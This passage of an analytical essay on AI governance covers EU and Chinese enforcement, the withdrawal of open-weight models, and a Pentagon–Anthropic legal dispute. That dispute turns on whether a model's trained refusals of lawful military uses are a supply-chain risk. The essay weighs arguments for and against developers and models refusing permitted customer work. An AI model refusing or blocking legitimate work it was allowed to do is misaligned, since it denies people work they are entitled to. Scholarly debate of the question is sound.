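Companies can also launch later in Europe, or not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American release. European iPhone users waited about five months longer than Americans for Apple's AI features, a delay Apple blamed on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

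These delays came before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and other European laws caused at least two of them. The delays suggest that Europe is too large a market for most companies to abandon, but that companies can treat it separately when they want to. Their ability to do so supports Christoph, as does Meta's exclusion of the EU from its Llama 4 licence, although Europeans can still find copies of the weights.

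Toma (2026) makes a broader objection in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. Access to European customers was enough leverage for privacy rules, but frontier AI also depends on chips and data centres that American companies control, and Europe can't create those by passing laws. This is a good reason to doubt that the EU can attract or replace frontier developers, but a weaker reason to doubt that a company selling to Europeans will obey a rule it can easily follow.

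### Duties on platforms and deployers

Regulators often find it easier to reach a company that distributes or uses an AI system than the company that made it. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied restrict what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities therefore often have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act.

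Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell, supply or use an AI system to make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the law if it offers a system made for this purpose. A provider also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without making significant technical changes and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it. A line in the terms of use would probably not be enough. Companies that use the system break the ban only if they make such images deliberately, and national criminal law mostly governs what private individuals do.

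Open image models will be difficult to classify. Somebody might download a general model and add a small adapter file, trained on a celebrity's photographs, that lets it produce fake nudes. Adding the file takes a few clicks, but making it takes some skill, so lawyers could argue about whether the change is "significant". The open-source exemption would not help the provider, because it does not cover banned practices. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

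On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, officials want to know how these services prevent people from finding and downloading nudification apps. The apps' makers may be anonymous and abroad, but Google, Apple and Meta have offices and income in Europe.

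If an app disappears from both stores, most phone users can no longer install it easily. The payment companies had similar power over Civitai, but a European platform rule comes from a legislature, and an app maker that loses its listing is entitled to reasons and can complain. People can still use websites or run a model at home, so the rule mainly protects against casual abuse. Casual abuse may be much of the total, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate is more likely to use an app than to install a model.

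A platform can also be the developer. In January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualised images connected with its Grok tool. X could change both the tool and the rules for posting the images, so it could not shift responsibility to another supplier.

Deployers are the easiest for regulators to reach but often know the least about the model. William Fry advises businesses to ask their suppliers to confirm that a tool has adequate safeguards and marks its output as AI-generated, which the Act also requires. A large bank can make this a condition of a contract, and the developer may comply to keep the bank as a customer. A national regulator can then use the bank to influence a developer it couldn't order directly. A village clinic doesn't have that bargaining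 power, so if the law makes it responsible for a fault in the weights, it can only stop using the product.

### China checks services before launch

China's registration system for public AI services also has a shorter local procedure for companies that only connect their product to a model already on the register. By the end of 2024, 105 services had used it.

App stores help enforce China's rules. In August 2023 Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store after the government tightened its rules. Since September 2025, app stores in China have had to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check how the apps label it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked, and China already has the technical means to do this.

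The Chinese system leaves fewer gaps than the European one because companies have to identify themselves before they get customers. It also lets officials censor what a model says about politics. A democracy could copy the register without the censorship, for example by asking only for a contact address and test results. But it would have more trouble blocking every unregistered foreign service without restricting its citizens' access to lawful information. Neither system covers people who download model weights and run them privately.

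### Withdrawing an open-weight model

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its weights on an American hub. The Commission tests the model and finds that it gives serious help to people who want to hack power stations. After talks with the developer fail, the Commission asks it to withdraw the model from the EU market.

The developer is the provider, so it must comply. If it also sells online access to European companies, the threat of a fine and lost sales may persuade it to do so. If it earns nothing in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect the fine, because a Chinese court is unlikely to help. Foreign developers of such models must appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative handles documents and questions and has no control over the weights.

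A developer ordered to withdraw or recall a model could delete its page on the hub but do little more, because it has no way to disable files on other people's computers. The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from laws on physical products, which a manufacturer can ask shops to return. The AI Act defines them only for systems. Withdrawal means stopping the supply, and recall means getting a system back from deployers or disabling it.

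The Commission could not address the same request to the hub, because that power covers only providers. The Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines them as companies that supply systems, and a weights file is only a model. The Commission or a national authority could try the Digital Services Act instead. Under that law, a hosting company that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. No court seems to have decided whether a withdrawn model counts as illegal content. A hub with a Paris office would probably cooperate, perhaps by blocking access only for European visitors, but one without staff or money in Europe could refuse.

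Large cloud companies would probably stop offering the model in Europe within days, because their European business is worth far more than one model. Companies that had built products on it would face more uncertainty, because the Commission's request is addressed only to the developer. National authorities would have to examine their products separately, although many companies would drop the model to reassure customers and insurers.

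The developer might also change its licence to exclude the EU, as Meta did. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. That company would have to meet the duties for a model with systemic risk without having trained it, which few could do.

Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, could keep hosting a copy, and people could share the file by torrent. Private users and everyone outside the EU could ignore the order. Within a few weeks the model might disappear from European clouds and most commercial products but still run on home computers and on servers whose owners said nothing about it.

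The order would therefore work badly against the hackers who prompted it. It would work much better against a fault such as dangerous advice about electrical wiring, because most victims would be using ordinary products from companies that obey the law. Against the hackers, the Commission would do better to tell power companies what the model can do, before announcing the order, so that they can repair the weaknesses.

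### The invented case inside and outside the EU

If country D belonged to the EU, the AI Act would require little of the developer in A. The model falls below the threshold for systemic risk, and if the licence was open enough, the developer would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, neither of which would reveal the wrong doses.

The firm in D did far too little fine-tuning to become the provider of the model, but it is the provider of the medicine service. It must tell parents that they are talking to a machine. A service that recommends a dose for a particular child is probably also a medical device, and EU law has long required evidence that such devices are safe. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products start only in August 2028, so the older medical law would offer children more protection.

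The firm could use the Commission's complaint channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, but a wrong dose does not prove that the developer broke any rule. The compute provider and the hub would have no duty under the Act to check the model's output about medicines.

D is outside the EU, so copying the AI Act word for word would not give it the EU's market. It would do better with a rule that is easy to follow, such as requiring every service that gives children's doses to take the number from the national medicines database and show the parent the entry. The firm's software could look up the dose and use the model only to write the sentence around it, so the firm wouldn't have to repair the weights or prove where the fault came from.

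D could ask foreign chatbot companies to send parents in D to the same database. This would cost them little, and some would probably agree. D could also ask Apple and Google to remove medicine apps that ignore the rule, and fine clinics that use those apps. A parent who asks a downloaded model at home would still get whatever dose the model produces.

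## Who ought to decide

D's regulator would protect children better if it could make the foreign developer correct its model, so in that case the gap between legal authority and de facto control does harm. Who ought to decide is less obvious when a government is the customer and wants a developer to lift a restriction. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic litigated such a dispute in two courts, which disagreed.

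### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 they could use a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the defence department used the model.

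In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

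On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a company out of defence work. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

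Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

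### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled the first illegal. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

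On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation need not be malicious. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company does so "with noble intentions".

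By then the department had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought the risk remained, because a delivered model can still refuse requests. For example, an officer might ask a copy running on a closed network, which Anthropic cannot reach, to plan a strike. If its training makes it likely to refuse such requests, it may refuse, even though Anthropic does nothing that day and never learns of the request. Anthropic would have exercised its control months earlier, when it trained the model. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

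This is correct as a description of how closed models work, because the customer can't train a refusal out without the developer's help. But the reasoning covers nearly every supplier, since the large developers all train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis that leans towards Anthropic, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too. The department's best answer is that a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" will probably remove a refusal that gets in the way, whereas Anthropic had said it would keep two limits.

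The courts also read the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The two rulings conflict directly on free speech. Lin found retaliation, while the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whatever the company said in public.

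Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as requiring malicious intent, as the law in the California case does, and nobody had shown any. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban still stands, but according to Mondaq it covers work for the department, so a contractor may still use Claude in unrelated parts of its business.

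### When the gap is a fault

Lazar applies three tests to any power some people have over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Using power for good ends satisfies only the first. The second requires clear limits, rules that people know in advance, and ways to challenge a decision and replace those who made it. On the third, Lazar argues that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and that wisdom or competence is not enough. He applies these tests to companies as well as governments, and makes them stricter as the stakes rise.

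Neither side in the Pentagon dispute had a clear claim to decide. Anthropic's two limits were narrow, and the department could read them before it signed or buy from another company. But nobody had elected Anthropic to decide how the army uses software, whereas the administration was elected and was using laws that Congress had passed. Both courts nonetheless found that the department had skipped steps the law required before a designation, though the majority on the Washington court thought this did not affect the outcome.

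Lazar also argues that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. None of them can prove they were appointed, so in his view the town has given them no authority. Refusals trained into a model raise a similar problem, because the user sees only that the model won't answer. A developer could reduce it by publishing what it trains its models to refuse and why. Governments can fail this test too. For example, the letter restricting Fable 5 became public only through journalists.

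These tests suggest that the gap is a fault when the people affected by a decision can neither avoid it nor question or replace whoever makes it. The gap matters much less when they can go elsewhere, as the department could within months. Sometimes it protects people. A government that needs engineers' help to watch its whole population will find such surveillance harder if the engineers can refuse.

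Lazar's account fits best when the people affected belong to one political community. Parents in D are not part of the electorate that chose the US government or of the company that made their chatbot. Even Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so D's citizens would not have had that protection whichever side prevailed.

### Should elected governments have the last word?

Voters can remove a government, but a company can change its policy in a closed board meeting. Military decisions also put lives at risk, and a commander needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.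 Amodei conceded much of this when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The hardest problem for this position is that if Congress has passed no rules on AI surveillance, a clause permitting every lawful use leaves the decision to officials instead of the elected legislature. Congress could fix this by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would set the limits. That would be better than relying on whichever company holds the contract. But people in other countries would still have no say, and many governments with authority over AI have never won a free election.

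An election authorises a government to act only within limits. A government that can make the final decision on a contract may still owe the other party notice, reasons and a hearing.

### May developers refuse?

Most people may decline work they think is wrong, and the founders of an AI company don't lose that freedom when they build something useful. Developers also know things their customers don't. Amodei told the department that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A customer who ignores such a warning may get people killed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief in Washington supporting the company, speaking for themselves and not their employers.

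Knowing a product well doesn't give its maker a right to rule the people who use it. Surgeons know more than patients about operations, but patients still decide whether to have one. The objection to letting developers decide becomes stronger as their number falls. If the only three suppliers all refuse a use, they have in effect banned it, and they may next ban something harmless, such as criticism of a government they need to please.

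Developers therefore have the best case for refusing when they do it openly, before the customer depends on them, and while others sell something comparable. Anthropic met these conditions on the contract it was negotiating, but less clearly with agencies that had already built Claude into their work. The case is weaker when a developer trains a model to refuse certain uses without telling customers, who then have a reasonable complaint.

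### Should the deployer decide?

Wang (2026) defends a third answer in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. Wang, who works for a Toronto company and favours a particular system for approving what AI agents do, compares two arrangements. In one, the developer of the most capable models has the final say. In the other, the organisation that authorises an action has it, because it has to answer for the result.

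Suppose a bank's AI agent is about to send customer records to a contractor abroad. The developer knows how often its models make mistakes but not whether the bank's contracts allow the transfer, which country the contractor is in or whose approval the bank requires. Wang calls a developer's control over such decisions "authority without consequence". He recommends a system in which software first checks whether the bank's rules allow the transfer, then opens a record of the proposed action, notes the assumptions behind it, gets approval and records the outcome. The record works with any developer's model, so the bank can change suppliers without losing its evidence.

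Wang would let developers test models and hold back dangerous capabilities, but let deployers decide on each concrete action. In support, he cites official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, much of which makes organisations responsible for how they use AI. This support is modest, because a government can hold an organisation responsible for its choices without giving it the final say over them. The American framework he cites is also voluntary.

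Wang's division doesn't work for the issue Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about, because a refusal trained into a model falls on both sides of it. The refusal limits what the model can do, which Wang leaves to the developer, and also determines whether a particular action happens, which he leaves to the deployer. A detailed approval record doesn't help if the model won't carry out the approved action.

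The deployer often doesn't suffer the worst consequences either. The Pentagon would have deployed Claude, but a mistake would have harmed the people under surveillance or in the path of a weapon. In the invented case, the firm in D might lose its business while the children lose their health. Wang's position is convincing for decisions that mostly affect the organisation itself, such as whether an agent may change its accounting system. When a decision may hurt other people, somebody outside the organisation needs the power to stop it.

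### What about the people who depend on it?

The fourth position is that the people who contribute to and rely on shared datasets, computing power and models should make the decisions about them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* traces the main argument against this to the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In 1968 he described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage it does, so all of them add animals until the pasture is ruined. The communities that Elinor Ostrom studied avoided this by limiting who could use the resource and how much they could take.

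Hardin's argument about the commons is relevant to AI even though copying a dataset doesn't use it up, because checking the data, hosting it and defending its licence take work that people can leave to others. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation that looks after their data, much as members own a credit union. In a data trust, a trustee with a legal duty to the people whose data it holds decides who may use it. Some Indigenous communities claim a collective right over data about them, because a company could otherwise get consent from individuals and ignore the group's objections.

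Clinics in D and neighbouring countries could form such a cooperative. They would pool checked medicine leaflets and test questions, vote on who may use them, and cut off a firm that refuses to correct wrong doses. Members understand the local medicines better than a foreign developer does, and because they use the data, they have a reason to keep it accurate.

The most difficult question is whom to include. If only the clinics vote, the parents who rely on the answers have no say, but if everybody affected votes, few of them will have the time or knowledge to take part. A community can also run a resource well for its members while harming outsiders, as fraudsters sharing a model would. Members can pool data they already have, but most groups could not afford the compute to train a frontier model. Public programmes such as EuroHPC, which pools European supercomputers, pay for compute with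 government money, and the government then usually decides who gets time on the machines.

Shared ownership suits communities that can identify their members and pay their own costs. It would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute, because the people autonomous weapons put at risk don't form a group that could own the weapons' software.

### What stronger state control can do

Other kinds of state control can favour large developers, as licensing does. Anthropic spent 18 months in security vetting before it could support classified projects, and it kept a separate version of its model for the government. A start-up with only enough money for a year can afford neither. Hegseth's order of January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract adds another condition. Meeting it requires only a signature, but it excludes developers that object to particular uses. Over time the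 department could be left with a few large suppliers that won't refuse its requests, and it would then depend on them more.

A government could also use the power against its own people. If officials can make a company remove its limits on surveillance, the remaining protection comes from courts, legislators and the press. Where those are weak, the company's refusal may be the only obstacle. The danger is smaller in the United States, where Anthropic could sue and win one of its two cases. But after watching a rival lose billions of dollars in business, as Anthropic says it did, a company may decide not to object. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's argument that the Washington ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

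The government can get much of what it needs without this power. The department could have stopped buying Claude and switched to another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Just Security distinguishes changing suppliers from a government-wide ban and pressure on third parties, which it calls a legal sanction. Being limited to changing suppliers does the military little harm when it has alternatives. If only one company could supply something essential to a country's defense, the argument for compelling it to do so would be much stronger, and the law would need to set out in advance when officials may compel it, for how long and at what price.

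### Competition and utility-style rules

Another way to limit private power is to regulate how large companies treat their customers, without letting officials decide what AI is for. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* borrows tools that American law has long applied to networks and utilities such as railways and electricity companies. It recommends these over ordinary antitrust cases, which take years, deal with one company at a time and begin only after the harm is done, as the Justice Department's long inquiry into Nvidia illustrates. American courts have also narrowed many of the relevant antitrust doctrines over the past forty years.

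The article's tools include:

- structural separation, which stops a company from owning businesses at two stages, for example by barring a cloud company from developing models that compete with its customers' models
- non-discrimination rules, which make a company serve similar customers on similar terms
- interoperability rules, which make systems work together, so that a customer can switch more easily
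- public options, such as a government data centre that sells time alongside private ones.

A non-discrimination rule would matter most in a shortage. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips. Its own laboratory wants 8,000, one outside developer wants 6,000 and another wants 2,000. Without a rule, the company could serve its laboratory first and leave 2,000 for the others to share. A rule requiring equal proportions would give everyone 62.5% of what they asked for, without the regulator having to judge any of the models. The laboratory would get 5,000 chips and the outside developers would get 3,750 and 1,250.

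Customers might request more chips than they need, so the regulator would have to make them pay for what they request. The company might also build fewer data centres if its own laboratory no longer gets priority. Utility regulators have sometimes kept new companies out to guarantee the income of established ones. The article argues that the proposed rules would encourage innovation because smaller businesses could rely on fair access. This seems plausible for chips and cloud services, but it depends on regulators not shutting out new companies.

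The same rule works badly for models. If developers had to serve every lawful customer for every lawful use, the law would impose on all of them what Hegseth demanded from Anthropic, and they could no longer refuse to help with lawful surveillance. Even for cloud companies, a duty to serve everyone might have stopped Microsoft from cutting off the Israeli military unit that stored recordings of Palestinians' calls. A legislature could allow companies to refuse service under published rules that they apply equally to all customers. Microsoft could then have cut off the unit, provided its terms already forbade mass surveillance and it treated other armies the same way.

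More competition can also weaken the protection that refusals give, because when one developer turns a customer down, a rival has a reason to accept. That is welcome if the first developer was being arbitrary, but harmful if it was right about the danger. Making every supplier refuse something, such as helping to build a biological weapon, requires a law that binds them all.

Utility-style rules don't protect customers from the state either. A cloud company that treats everyone equally must still obey sanctions, so the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have lost his email anyway. Splitting a large company into several makes it harder for a government to stop everything with one letter, but each smaller company has less money to fight in court. D would again have to accept rules written in Washington, Brussels or Beijing. It could still require its own clinics to buy services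 they can move to another supplier, so they would lose less if a supplier raised its prices or stopped serving the country.
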